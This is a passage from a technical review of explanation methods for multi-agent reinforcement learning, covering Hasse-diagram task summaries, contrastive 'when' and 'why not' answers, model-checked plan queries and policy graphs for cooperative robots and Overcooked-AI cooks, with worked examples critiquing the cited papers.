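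The path may even describe a plan that the team never followed. Suppose that in 40 of 100 runs the team rescues the victim first, then removes the obstacle, and the aerial robot puts out the fire. In the other 60 it removes the obstacle first, and a ground robot puts out the fire. After the obstacle is removed, those 60 runs split evenly between two abstract states, because in half of them the aerial robot has already detected the victim. Once both tasks are done, all 100 runs are in the same abstract state, if the same robots did each task. The graph doesn't record how a run reached that state, so it gives "victim first, ground robot fights the fire" a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, higher than any other path, although no run followed it.

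Boggess and colleagues call the summary sound because it comes from the most probable path of a sound graph. But they define soundness for single transitions, and a path can join transitions from different runs. The 2023 paper describes the chart more cautiously, as a summary of one possible execution. One remedy is to make a chart for each sampled run and count how often each chart occurs. For plans X and Y, this would correctly give 60% and 40%. The method works well only if the same charts keep recurring.

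### One task list per robot

Sorting tasks into the columns of a chart also requires a common clock, which a decentralized team may lack. The 2025 method of Boggess and colleagues therefore starts with a separate sequence of completed tasks for each robot, inferred from that robot's rewards and changes of state. The method assumes that robots finish a joint task at the same moment.

The method uses these lists to build a Hasse diagram, a graph that shows which tasks precede which. It creates one node for each task and labels it with every robot that completed the task. It then draws an arrow from a common starting node to each robot's first task, and from each task on a robot's list to the next. Finally, it removes any arrow between two nodes that a longer route already connects, a step called transitive reduction.

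The plan in the earlier chart makes a good example to work by hand:

| Robot | Its task sequence | New arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial robot | Victim, fire | Start → victim, victim → fire |
| Ground robot 1 | Obstacle | Start → obstacle |
| Ground robot 2 | Victim, obstacle | Victim → obstacle |

The aerial robot and ground robot 2 share the victim node, and the two ground robots share the obstacle node. The arrow from the start to the obstacle is now redundant, because the route from the start through the victim to the obstacle gives the same order. That leaves three arrows:

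- start → victim
- victim → obstacle
- victim → fire

The diagram preserves the cooperation and shows that the rescue came first. Ground robot 1 took no part in the rescue, but the diagram still places its only task, the obstacle, after the rescue because ground robot 2 did both. No route connects the obstacle and the fire because no robot did both, even though the chart showed them in order and the mission rules require that order. If ground robot 2 had also put out the fire, its list would have been victim, obstacle, fire, and the diagram would have been a single chain.

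For large teams, the researchers suggest including only the robots or tasks that the user cares about, but this can be risky. In the example, if the operator leaves out ground robot 2, the diagram no longer shows that the rescue came before the removal of the obstacle. It also labels each of the two joint tasks with only one robot, as if the aerial robot had rescued the victim alone. A safer filter would keep every robot that shares a task with the selected ones.

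### What the theorem covers

Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct and complete. It is correct if every route through it shows any robot's tasks it includes in the order that robot did them. It is complete if, for each robot, at least one route contains all of that robot's tasks in order. In the example, the route from the start through the victim to the fire contains all of the aerial robot's tasks, and the route through the victim to the obstacle contains all of both ground robots' tasks.

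The proof of completeness follows the construction. The method draws an arrow between each pair of consecutive tasks on a robot's list and removes an arrow only if another route leads from the first task to the second, so it always preserves the robot's sequence. The proof of correctness works by contradiction. A route that reversed two of a robot's tasks would mean the later task had happened first.

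That argument depends on robots finishing joint tasks at the same moment. Suppose two robots share tasks A and B but log them at slightly different times, so that one list reads A, B and the other B, A. The method would draw arrows from A to B and from B to A, and a graph with such a loop doesn't give an order. A robot that did A, then B, then A again would cause the same problem, so each task also has to occur only once per run.

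The paper presents this as a theorem about policy summaries, but the theorem covers only a single run. It guarantees that the diagram doesn't misreport any robot's sequence in that run. The diagram may still omit orders that an onlooker could have seen, as the obstacle and the fire show, and the guarantee doesn't extend to the next run. To show what the team may do in future, the researchers suggest simulating many runs and reporting a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one.

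### Unknown order and varying order

The 2025 paper says that branches in the diagram represent nondeterminism in the order of tasks. For a diagram of one run, this description can mislead. In that run the two tasks did happen in some order, or at the same moment. The robots' lists just don't show which. Whether the order changes from run to run is a separate question, and a missing arrow doesn't settle it:

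| | Order is the same in every run | Order varies between runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots' lists link the two tasks** | The diagrams all show the same order | Different diagrams show different orders |
| **Robots' lists do not link them** | The diagrams show no order | The diagrams show no order |

As long as the aerial robot fights the fire, removing the obstacle and fighting the fire belong in the bottom left cell, because their order never changes but no diagram shows it. If ground robot 2 sometimes rescues the victim before removing the obstacle and sometimes after, those two tasks belong in the top right cell. Each diagram then shows a definite order, and someone who sees only one will think that the team always works in that order.

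The two kinds of uncertainty also need different remedies. If the order is unknown, it helps to have a common clock or to add the rules of the mission, such as the fact that the obstacle blocks the way to the fire. In a simulation, researchers could record the step at which each task finishes. If the order varies between runs, timing one run more precisely won't help, and the operator needs to know how often each order occurs. The summary should make clear whether the evidence is incomplete or the team's behaviour varies, for example by saying "the robots' records do not show whether the fire or the obstacle came first" or "the victim came first in 60 of 100 runs".

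*TLdR*, by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, gives a stricter kind of summary. It reports only the landmarks of a single agent's policy, which are facts that must become true in every run, and the order in which they become true. In one example, an assistant plans a trip to the airport, with many branches for delays and other contingencies. The summary lists the waypoints that every branch includes, such as the shuttle station, the airport and the gate. Some landmarks come from the policy rather than the task, as when a policy always puts the traveller in a taxi even though there are other ways to reach the flight.

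For the rescue team, the task would impose the order "obstacle before fire", while "victim before obstacle" would qualify only if the team never did the reverse. This avoids treating the order seen in one run as a general rule, but it would leave out a plan that the team follows 95% of the time. The method also needs a model of the environment and a table of the policy's action in every reachable state, which would be hard to produce for a team of neural networks.

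### Small diagrams, and many of them

Boggess and colleagues compared their diagrams with a baseline adapted from single-agent work. The baseline gives each agent its own graph of the task sequences observed in 100 runs and places the graphs side by side. They tested both on four kinds of mission, including one in which agents stand on pressure plates to open doors for each other:

| Mission | Agents | Tasks | Nodes in diagram | Arrows in diagram | Nodes in baseline | Arrows in baseline |
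|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7.88 | 534 | 525 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10.83 | 723 | 714 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 1,274 | 1,270 |
| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 265 | 258 |

The diagram's 8 nodes and the baseline's 534 are not comparable, because the figures for the diagrams are averages for one run, while the baseline contains the sequences of all the agents from all 100 runs. Drawing a diagram for each of the 100 rescue runs would take 800 nodes, more than the baseline. Every diagram in the table also has one node per task plus the start, so the count would stay at 8 however erratically the nine robots behaved.

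The diagrams show each joint task once, with the names of all the agents involved, whereas a reader of the baseline has to find joint tasks by comparing nine graphs. How much this helps depends on the mission. In the warehouse, the diagrams have 20 nodes and 19 arrows, the same as four separate task lists joined only at the start would have. If the diagrams do have that shape, they show almost nothing about coordination.

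The results were similar for agents trained without a central phase. The rescue diagrams again had 8 nodes and an average of 7.79 arrows, while the baseline had 350 nodes and 341 arrows. Training did not converge in the largest foraging and warehouse missions, so the researchers used smaller ones.

Each diagram is small, but the 100 runs of the nine-robot rescue mission produced 100 different ones. Boggess and colleagues point out that the number of arrows took only six different values, and they take this as a sign of regular structure. But two diagrams with the same number of arrows may assign every task to different robots and order the tasks differently, so an operator learns very little from the number.

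This variety undermines the suggestion to report the most frequent diagram, because every diagram in that mission occurred exactly once. The sample is also unlikely to have missed a common plan, since a diagram that accounted for even 5% of all runs would have about a 96% chance of appearing at least twice in 100 independent runs. The next run will probably differ from whichever diagram the operator receives.

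Some of the variety may not matter to the operator. If two ground robots are identical, diagrams that differ only in which one removed the obstacle could be grouped as the same plan, which might reveal a plan that recurs. The published method keeps the robots' names, so it does not group them. In their study with observers, Boggess and colleagues replaced the diagrams with a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules, and showed the three most frequent plans from 100 runs with their percentages. For the nine-robot mission, each percentage would have been 1%.

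## Answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions

If a team produced 100 different plans in 100 runs, a summary of any one of them is a poor guide to the next run. The operator may still need the answer to a narrower question, such as what has to happen before the aerial robot rescues the victim. In 2022, Boggess and colleagues gave three kinds of question a fixed form, with gaps for the user to fill:

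- *When do [agents] do [actions]?* The answer is a condition under which the action occurs.
- *Why don't [agents] do [actions] in [states]?* The answer is a difference between the given state and the states in which the agents do act that way.
- *What do [agents] do in [predicates]?* The answer is an action. The predicates are features such as "victim detected".

"Why not" questions call for a contrastive explanation. *BXRL* (2026) follows the usual terminology, in which the fact is what happened and the foil is what the person expected instead. According to the psychologist Hilton, quoted in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), every "why" question contains an implicit "rather than". Someone who asks why the ground robots don't remove the obstacle may mean "rather than stand still" or "rather than help with the victim first". The fixed form resolves this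 ambiguity by comparing the present state with states in which the same robots removed the obstacle. It can't answer the question about order, for which the researchers later built a separate method.

*Why this and not that?* (2025) draws on the philosopher Lipton's stricter requirement that a contrastive explanation should compare the causes of the fact with the absence of corresponding causes of the foil. The 2022 method looks for differences between states, which may not be causes.

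### Sorting states and shrinking the difference

The basic procedure comes from Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*. Adapted to a team, it answers a "when" question in four steps:

1. Go through the abstract states that the team reached in sampled runs. Put a state in the target set if the team took the queried action there, and in the non-target set if it did not.
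2. Write each state as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each feature of each robot.
3. Find a short logical formula that is true of every target state and false of every non-target state.
4. Insert the formula into a sentence template.

The third step uses the Quine-McCluskey procedure, a standard way of simplifying logical formulas. It merges pairs of strings that differ in a single digit and drops that digit because it makes no difference. When no more merging is possible, it chooses the smallest set of merged strings that covers all the targets.

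Take the question "When does the aerial robot rescue the victim?" and only three features, which record whether the aerial robot, ground robot 1 and ground robot 2 detect the victim. Suppose the samples contain all eight combinations and the rescue occurs in three of them: 110, 101 and 111. The strings 110 and 111 differ only in the last digit, so they merge into 11–. The strings 101 and 111 merge into 1–1. Nothing else merges, and both results are necessary to cover the three targets:

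$$(\text{aerial} \wedge \text{ground}_1) \vee (\text{aerial} \wedge \text{ground}_2)$$

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The template produces the sentence "The aerial robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 detects the victim, or it detects the victim and ground robot 2 detects the victim."

For a "why not" question, the state that the user asks about becomes the only target, and the states in which the action occurs become the non-targets. Suppose the aerial robot has found the victim but neither ground robot has (state 100). The formula must be true of 100 and false of 110, 101 and 111. The shortest such formula is "not ground robot 1 and not ground robot 2", so the answer is that neither ground robot detects the victim. The answer leaves out the aerial robot because it detects the victim in every state compared.

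In state 000, where no robot has found the victim, the shortest formula is "not aerial", because the aerial robot detects the victim in every successful state. The resulting answer, that the aerial robot doesn't detect the victim, is true, but if the operator then sends the aerial robot to the victim, the state becomes 100 and there is still no rescue. Removing a minimal difference that distinguishes failure from success may therefore not be enough to produce success.

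"When" answers also do not reflect how often the team takes an action in a given state. A state counts as a target even if the team took the action there on only one of 100 visits. The answer therefore gives the conditions under which a rescue has happened at least once, though "the aerial robot rescues the victim when" sounds like a description of what the robot normally does.

### Combinations that nobody observed

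Real samples leave out most combinations. The three-robot rescue team reached only 63 of the 262,144 possible abstract states. Someone has to decide how the procedure treats the missing combinations, and that decision can change the answer. Suppose the samples contain only four of the eight combinations in the example, with rescues in 110 and 101 and no rescue in 000 and 100.

| Treatment of unseen combinations | Resulting condition for a rescue |
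|---|---|
| Free to count as either | Ground robot 1 detects the victim, or ground robot 2 does |
| Counted as states without a rescue | The aerial robot and exactly one ground robot detect the victim |

Both conditions fit the samples perfectly but describe the mission incorrectly. The first omits the aerial robot because no sampled state showed a ground robot at the victim without it. The second excludes states with two ground robots at the victim only because none were sampled.

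An answer that Boggess and colleagues print for the unfiltered method shows that unseen combinations could count as either. According to this answer, the aerial robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 does not detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 does not detect the obstacle. The first alternative fixes only two of the 18 features, so it is true of 65,536 combinations, far more than the team reached. The answer doesn't mention that a ground robot has to help. The clauses about the fire and the obstacle probably reflect where ground robot 1 happened to be during rescues.

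Even a formula based on complete samples only describes the states in which an agent chooses an action. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bridging the Gap* that Hayes and Shah don't try to answer why the agent chooses it. People tend to explain an action by what it makes possible later. For *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 participants watched trained agents play StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations, most of which referred to a future action that depended on the current one. The paper builds its explanations from chains in which A enables B and B causes C. For the rescue team, such an explanation might be that clearing the obstacle lets a robot reach the fire, which a list of features true at the moment of clearing can't express.

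### Bringing partners into the answer

Boggess and colleagues add a relevance filter so that explanations include partners but not coincidences. Before sorting the states, the method uses mission information supplied by a person to look up which robots and features are relevant to the queried action and which combinations of actions the task requires. For the aerial robot's rescue, all three robots are relevant, but the only relevant features are "victim detected" and "victim rescued". The action must occur together with a rescue action by ground robot 1 or ground robot 2, so a state in which the aerial robot attempts the rescue alone no longer counts as a target.

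The filter reduces the number of yes-or-no variables from 18 to 6, which matters because the cost of the Quine-McCluskey procedure grows exponentially. With $n$ variables, the paper's bound is proportional to $3^n / \ln n$, which is about 134 million for 18 variables and about 407 for 6. The researchers set a limit of one hour and measured these times on a laptop:

| Mission | Agents | "When", unfiltered | "When", filtered | "Why not", unfiltered | "Why not", filtered |
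|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 0.072 s | 0.001 s | 0.087 s | 0.001 s |
| Search and rescue | 4 | over 1 hour | 0.031 s | over 1 hour | 0.015 s |
| Search and rescue | 5 | over 1 hour | 0.074 s | over 1 hour | 0.023 s |
| Foraging | 4 | 3.6 s | 0.001 s | 3.7 s | 0.002 s |
| Foraging | 9 | over 1 hour | 0.20 s | over 1 hour | 0.10 s |
| Warehouse | 4 | 3.3 s | 0.083 s | 0.023 s | 0.001 s |
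| Warehouse | 19 | over 1 hour | 3.9 s | over 1 hour | 0.057 s |

According to the paper's text, the unfiltered method's failures occur with more than four agents, but the results include a failure with four. Filtered answers are also usually shorter. For the "when" question with four foraging agents, filtering reduced the number of alternatives from 10 to 2. With five rescue robots, the filtered answer still had 10 alternatives joined by "or", which is a lot to read in the field.

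The gain in speed is real, but the improvement in content is harder to assess because a person wrote into the filter beforehand that a rescue takes two robots, so the method didn't discover this. The filter also removes anything that its author considered irrelevant. Suppose the team always clears the obstacle before it rescues anyone, although the rules don't require this. An operator waiting for the rescue would want to know, but a filtered answer can't mention it because the filter has removed the features about the obstacle. Filtered answers therefore reflect the rules of the task more than the habits of the policy, and the operator may already know the rules.

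"What" questions need no logical minimization, and the method answered each within 25 milliseconds. Without the filter, the answer to "What does the aerial robot do when it detects the victim?" is that it can rescue the victim, move or wait. With the filter, the answer is that it is most likely to rescue the victim. This can be wrong, because the printed algorithm discards irrelevant actions before picking the most frequent one. If the robot waited 60 times, moved 25 times and attempted a rescue 15 times, and rescue was the only relevant action, the answer would still be that it is most likely to rescue the victim. An accurate answer would be "Of the relevant actions, it most often attempts a rescue."

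### "Must" and "may" when the order is unknown

The 2022 method works from joint states, so recording the samples requires knowing what all the robots were doing at the same moment. For decentralized teams, Boggess and colleagues instead start from one Hasse diagram per sampled run. They also changed the questions to be about tasks instead of single actions. The "what" question became "What do the agents do after [task]?"

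To answer a "when" question, the 2025 method finds the queried task in each diagram in which the queried robots completed it. The order of another task and the queried one is known only if a route of arrows connects them. Otherwise, the method records the other task's features in an uncertainty dictionary, which lists what may or may not have come first in that run. It then applies Quine-McCluskey as before, but treats every uncertain feature as true to avoid missing a possible precondition. The final explanation uses "must" for features with a known order and "may" for uncertain ones.

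In the paper's example, the question is when robots 2 and 4 do task C. The answer is that both robots must complete task C, task A must be completed, and task B may need to be. The first condition is circular, so only the conditions about A and B are useful.

The words "must" and "may" can mislead here, because "must" means that the robots' records show the order of the tasks and "may" means that they don't. In the plan from the earlier task chart, the aerial robot puts out the fire last. The plan's Hasse diagram has an arrow from the victim to the fire, but no route connects the obstacle with the fire. If the team followed this plan in every run and the filter kept all three tasks, the answer to "When does the aerial robot put out the fire?" would be roughly "The victim must be rescued. The obstacle may need to be removed." But the mission's rules require the team to remove the obstacle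 first, because it blocks the way to the fire, and don't require the rescue to come first.

How many features end up in each group depends heavily on the mission. Boggess and colleagues compared their answers to "when" questions with a baseline that applies Hayes and Shah's method to each robot separately and merges the results:

| Mission | Agents | Tasks | "Must" features | "May" features | Baseline features, all stated as certain |
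|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

In the warehouse, all 153 features were uncertain. Four robots and 19 tasks give only 76 robot-task pairs, so the count probably includes the same feature in several alternatives. The researchers attribute the result to highly asynchronous execution. A smaller warehouse with three robots and four tasks, trained without a central phase, also produced no "must" features and two "may" features, so size alone does not explain the result.

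An answer made up of 153 "may" clauses is of little use to the operator, because it names no condition to wait for and doesn't rank the possibilities. It is still better than the baseline's answer, which states 267 conditions as certain, because anyone who acted on those would be relying on an order that the joint records don't support. But one sentence would convey as much: "The robots' records do not show which tasks have to come before this one." A developer with a simulator could learn more by starting the robots with task B unfinished and checking whether they can still complete C. If they do so even once, B can be removed from the list of possible conditions.

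The answers to "what" questions use "certain" in another unusual way. The method reports a task as a certain successor if it directly follows the queried task in any of the sampled diagrams, even if it came next in only one of 100 runs. In the largest foraging mission, which has nine tasks, the answer listed eight certain successors, apparently every other item on the map. The order was certain in the runs where it appeared, but an operator can't tell from this list what the agents will do next.

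### Questions about a sequence

People often object to a whole plan. Boggess and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks why robots I and II don't clear the obstacle first and then leave robot II to put out the fire alone. They treat such a question as a list of steps $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$, each specifying a task and the robots that complete it. Tasks not on the list may happen at any time. The method first checks whether the team could ever carry out the steps in that order, and explains what prevents this only if the check fails.

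The check uses a formula of temporal logic, a kind of logic that can express what happens before what:

$$P_{>0}\big[\Diamond(\tau_1 \wedge \Diamond(\tau_2 \wedge \Diamond \cdots))\big]$$

The symbol ◇ means "eventually", and $P_{>0}$ means "with probability greater than zero". The formula is true if at least one path reaches $\tau_1$, later $\tau_2$, and so on. A program called a model checker searches all the paths through the graph of abstract states. If it finds such a path, the method reports that the sequence is feasible.

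If it finds none, the samples may just not include the behaviour, so the method collects more. It scores each state in the graph by how many steps of the query the path to that state has fulfilled, and excludes paths that have violated the query. It then runs the team from the highest-scoring states, giving preference to those with few samples. In the experiments, it added 10 such runs of at most 50 steps each and repeated the check.

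If the sequence still fails, the repair loop begins. The paper's example has a team that usually follows this plan:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot I** | – | Obstacle | Victim |
| **Robot II** | Fire | Obstacle | – |
| **Robot III** | Fire | – | Victim |

The user asks for a different sequence, in which robots I and II remove the obstacle, robot I rescues the victim alone, and robots II and III then fight the fire. No path fulfils even the first step. The method compares the states in which a team removed the obstacle with the other states, and uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm to derive a formula in which robots II and III have fought the fire and robots I and II have removed the obstacle. A robot can complete at most one task at a time, so robots II and III must have fought the fire earlier. The first part of the explanation is that the robots cannot remove the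 obstacle because they have to fight the fire first.

The method now moves the fire to the front of the query and checks again. The first two steps succeed but the third fails, so the second part of the explanation is: "The robots cannot rescue the victim because Robot I needs Robot III to help." Adding robot III to the rescue makes the sequence feasible, and the loop stops. An operator who learned only about the first failure would have proposed a corrected plan and then run into the second failure.

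Boggess and colleagues timed one feasible and one infeasible question in each of 12 missions. The largest mission of each type gave these results:

| Mission | Agents | Tasks | Steps in query | Feasible query | Infeasible query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 5 | 5 | 5 | 24.4 s | 89.8 s |
| Foraging | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 s | 20.5 s |
| Warehouse | 4 | 8 | 8 | 21.7 s | 85.2 s |
| Pressure plates | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1.4 s | 126.8 s |

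Across all 12 missions, the explanations took between 0.8 and 126.8 seconds. The slowest case had one of the smaller graphs, with 132 states, but its 9 agents and 5 tasks give 45 yes-or-no features, which may be why it took so long. The time needed for model checking can also grow very quickly with the length of the question, though none of these questions had more than eight steps. Two minutes is acceptable for a developer but may be too long for an operator deciding where to send a fire crew.

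### "Cannot", "does not" and "was not seen to"

"The robots cannot remove the obstacle" could be true for quite different reasons. The fire may physically block the way. The way may be clear, but the policy may have learned to deal with the fire first. Or the team may sometimes clear the obstacle first, just not in any of the recorded runs. Each possibility calls for a different sentence and a different response:

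| What is the case | Accurate wording | How to check | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules of the mission prevent it | "The robots cannot clear the obstacle while the fire burns" | Order two robots to try it in a simulator | A different site or different equipment |
| The policy avoids it | "The robots do not clear the obstacle while the fire burns" | Examine what the policy does in those states | Retraining, or a direct order |
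| The samples do not contain it | "We have not seen the robots clear the obstacle while the fire burns" | Run the team more often from those states | Perhaps nothing needs to change |

The 2023 method can produce the same "cannot" in all three cases, because it works only from samples of the trained team and has no separate list of the mission's rules. In the 2022 grid, the obstacle blocked the way to the fire. The 2023 paper's text gives no such rule for its own example, in which the fire has to come before the obstacle. "Robot I needs Robot III" is just as ambiguous, because robot II may have been able to help with the victim equally well but was always elsewhere.

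The wording is accurate in one case. If no sampled run contains the queried task, the method reports that nobody observed the task being completed. It could use the same wording whenever the evidence is a lack of samples.

Sreedharan and colleagues come closer to separating what the rules prevent an agent from doing from what it chooses not to do, although only for a single agent in a deterministic world. They test the user's alternative against a model of the environment. In their example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent jumps over a skull to reach a key. If the user asks why it doesn't walk straight left, the system explains that the move is impossible with a skull there. If the user asks why it doesn't attack the skull, an action that the researchers added for the example, the system explains that attacking has a cost of at least 500, whereas the agent's plan has a total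 cost of 20.

To find the missing precondition of an impossible action, their method lists all the concepts that are absent when the action fails. It then samples nearby states by random walks and, wherever the action works, crosses off any concept that is also absent there. For the rescue team, "the fire is out" would start on the list, and a single state in which two robots removed the obstacle beside a burning fire would eliminate it. Random walks can reach such a state even if the trained team never does. When Boggess and colleagues adapted this method as a baseline for teams, they sampled only from the trained policy, because the original needs many samples and scales poorly to teams. This change removed the method's means of distinguishing what an action requires from what the team usually does.

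The condition $P_{>0}$ also causes a problem, because neural networks that choose from a fixed list of actions usually give every action some probability, however small. If the team draws its actions from those probabilities, almost any sequence that the world permits has a non-zero chance of occurring. Under that condition, a mere habit could then never make a sequence infeasible. Someone who asks "Why don't they do this?" probably wants to know whether the team does it with any regularity, so a threshold such as 5% of runs would fit the question better than zero.

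### The proof and the sampling

Boggess and colleagues state the proposition that any sequence the method classifies as feasible is feasible under the policy, and that otherwise the method gives correct and complete explanations. An explanation is correct if it gives the cause of at least one failure in the query, and complete if it gives the causes of all of them.

The proof of the first half relies on every transition in the graph matching at least one sampled decision. As with the most likely path, however, a route through the graph may join transitions from different runs. Suppose ground robot 2 has to do all three tasks. If it rescues the victim and then clears the obstacle, its battery is too low to reach the fire, but if it does these two tasks in the opposite order, it has enough charge left. Both orders lead to the same abstract state, because the features record who completed which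 task but not the order or the charge. The graph includes a transition from that state to the fire, taken from runs in which the robot cleared the obstacle first. The model checker would therefore accept the sequence "victim, obstacle, fire", although no run could complete it. To prevent this, the method would have to reproduce the whole sequence with the actual policy before answering "yes".

The second half conflicts with the paper's own account of the sampling, where a query can be called infeasible "with high probability" if there are enough extra runs and they are long enough. The proposition omits this qualification. Its proof shows that the repair loop must end, because a query contains a finite number of failures and the method either repairs or removes each one. In the proof, the correctness and completeness of the explanations then follow "by definition". The proof doesn't show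 that the sequence is infeasible, or that the features in the formula caused the failure.

The paper does not quantify "high probability", and 10 extra runs are few. If each run had a 5% chance of showing the queried behaviour, none of the 10 would show it about 60% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require 59 runs. The original samples add some evidence, but probably least about states the team seldom visits, which an unusual plan is likely to pass through.

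Sreedharan and colleagues instead calculate a probability for each explanation. In simplified form, they reason that a precondition will be present every time the action works, whereas an irrelevant concept will be present only as often as it is in general. For example, an observer might start with even odds and see 10 successful actions, all with the concept present. If the concept is true in half of all states, the probability that it is a precondition rises to 99.9%. If it is true in 99% of states, the probability rises only to about 53%, because the concept would probably have been present each time anyway. In one of the paper's tests, the method identified the right precondition but gave it a probability of only 0.511 because the concept was so common.

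This problem is worse when the team is well trained. If the robots nearly always put out the fire early, "the fire is out" is true in most sampled states, so the fact that it is true whenever they clear the obstacle is weak evidence that the fire must be out for them to do so. The more consistently a team behaves, the less people can learn from its runs about whether it could act differently.

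## Recurring patterns of joint action in recorded runs

A team's usual behaviour is easier to identify than the limits of what it could do. A behaviour pattern is a combination or short sequence of actions that recurs across recorded runs. Researchers look for these patterns in low-level actions, such as "move north" or "attack enemy 2", without a predefined list of tasks.

The chart for the rescue robots could show "victim, obstacle, fire" only because someone had defined those three tasks and the reward marked each completion. If the ground robots always waited for each other two cells from the obstacle, the chart would not show it, because waiting is not a task. In a battle game, the only task may be to win, so a task chart would have a single entry and omit the moves, which are the interesting part.

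### Policy graphs

*Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024) looks for recurring patterns of behaviour in Overcooked-AI, a kitchen game for two cooks. The cooks put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. Each delivery earns 20 points and some earlier steps earn 3 or 5. Both cooks get the same reward, whoever did the work. The researchers trained a pair of agents for each of five kitchens.

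Their method builds a policy graph, in which nodes are abstract states and arrows are transitions, like the one Boggess and colleagues built for rescue robots. But each arrow shows one agent's action instead of the team's joint action, and the partner appears only in the state description. The number on an arrow is the share of visits to its starting state that were followed by that action and transition, so the numbers on the arrows leaving a node add up to 1.

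The researchers chose ten features, each with more than two possible values:

- what the agent is holding, and what its partner is holding (5 values each)
- the state of the pot (4 values)
- the next move towards each of six kinds of object, such as onions or dishes (6 values each)
- the direction in which the partner stands (8 values)

This allows 5 × 5 × 4 × 6⁶ × 8 = 37,324,800 abstract states. The largest graph, built from 1,500 recorded games, contained 8,566 of them, or about 0.02%.

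One printed extract shows a habit that a task summary would leave out. When the agent is holding a dish in front of the onions and there is finished soup in the pot, it moves right, towards the soup, 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time it tries to pick up an onion, which has no effect because its hands are full.

The graph can be used to answer the same three types of question as the method of Boggess and colleagues. For "What will you do in these states?", it gives the average probability of each action, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. For "When do you perform this action?", it lists the states in which the action is the most likely one. This avoids presenting an action taken once in 100 visits as normal behaviour, but it also omits states where the agent takes the action 40% of the time if another action is more frequent there. The lists can also be very long,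 and one graph returned 159 states for the action "interact". Domènech i Vila and colleagues suggest finding a small set of features that is sufficient for the action, as the Quine-McCluskey procedure does for the rescue robots.

To answer "Why did you not perform this action?", the method finds similar states in which the agent usually does perform it and lists the differences. In one example, a cook holding a dish moves left, and the user asks why it didn't move up. The method answers that the cook would move up if the way to the pot were right instead of up, the way to the serving area right instead of down, and the way to the soup up instead of left. This answer doesn't include the cook's reason for moving left, though a reader may guess from it that the cook was heading for the nearest soup. The researchers themselves call such output "arguably not an explanation".

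### Playing the game from the graph

To check whether the graphs are faithful, the researchers turned them into policies and ran them. At each step, the policy looks up the current abstract state in the graph. A greedy version always takes the most frequent action, while a stochastic version chooses actions with the recorded probabilities. If the state is missing from the graph, the policy uses a recorded state that differs in one feature, or acts at random if there is none.

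The researchers built each graph with four sets of features. One set contained nothing about the partner, two contained one partner feature each, and the last contained both. They then ran the rebuilt policies on 500 random seeds. The average rewards of the original pairs come from *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*:

| Kitchen | Need for cooperation | Original pair's average reward | Rebuilt policies |
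|---|---|---|---|
| simple | Not specified | 388 | Greedy version beat the original |
| unident_s | Each cook can make soup alone | 758 | Greedy version beat the original |
| random0 | Neither cook can make soup alone | 395 | Did well only with the partner's direction |
| random1 | Cooks must not block each other | 266 | Greedy version failed, stochastic version nearly matched the original |
| random3 | Cooks must not block each other | 63 | Partner's direction helped both versions |

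The result for random0 supports the argument that a description of one agent must include whatever links it to its teammates. In most of the kitchens, though, the rebuilt policies worked well enough without partner features, which also make the graph larger. In random0, adding both partner features raised the number of nodes from 1,793 to 4,392.

Where the greedy policies outperformed the originals, they were not exact copies. They may have done better by leaving out slips that an operator would want to know about, such as reaching for an onion with full hands. In random1, always choosing the most frequent action was harmful, possibly because a cook that repeats the same move in the same situation can't get out of its partner's way. A greedy policy in random0 met only 37 states missing from its graph, but spent 30.6% of its steps in them. The researchers recommend the stochastic graphs for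 explanations.

They also calculated the probability of the original agents' recorded games under each graph. The graphs without partner features scored best in all five kitchens, but that doesn't make them better descriptions. The score depends on how well a graph predicts the next abstract state as well as the action, and the next state is easier to predict when it has fewer features. A graph with a single node would always predict the next state correctly. Even if it treated all six actions as equally likely, its penalty over a 400-step game would be 400 × ln 6 ≈ 717, assuming natural logarithms. The graph without partner features had a penalty of 880 in the simple kitchen, so this single-node graph would score better despite containing no information about the agents.

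*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) extends the method to questions about purpose. A person proposes a desire that the agent might have, such as delivering soup in the kitchen, and the method measures how well the recorded behaviour supports it. An adjustable setting trades the reliability of the explanations against how much of the behaviour they cover. The explanations will not include a purpose that nobody has proposed.

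### MEASE: patterns from actions and times

A policy graph doesn't need a list of tasks, but somebody has to choose its features. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, avoid this by working only with what each agent did, when it did it and whether the run succeeded. Wai and Geng had earlier used a similar approach to describe the strategies of StarCraft agents. The newer method has five steps:

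1. **Record the team.** The researchers trained each team with QMIX, a method with centralized training and decentralized execution, then froze its policies and recorded 1,000 runs.
2. **Store the runs in an episodic memory.** A neural network stores each distinct event, meaning a combination of actions at a particular time. It then stores each run as a sequence of events and merges runs that are similar enough.
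3. **Average over time.** The method divides a stored run into intervals and averages the events in each.
4. **Keep shared actions.** It keeps an action only if at least two agents perform it in the same interval.
5. **Merge repeats.** If several intervals in a row contain the same actions, it combines them into one entry.

The memory preserves the order of events by reducing the strength of earlier ones each time a new one arrives. With a reduction of 10% per event, for example, three events in a row would have strengths of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the network can read them back in order. Two runs count as similar if their lists of strengths, $x$ and $w$, satisfy

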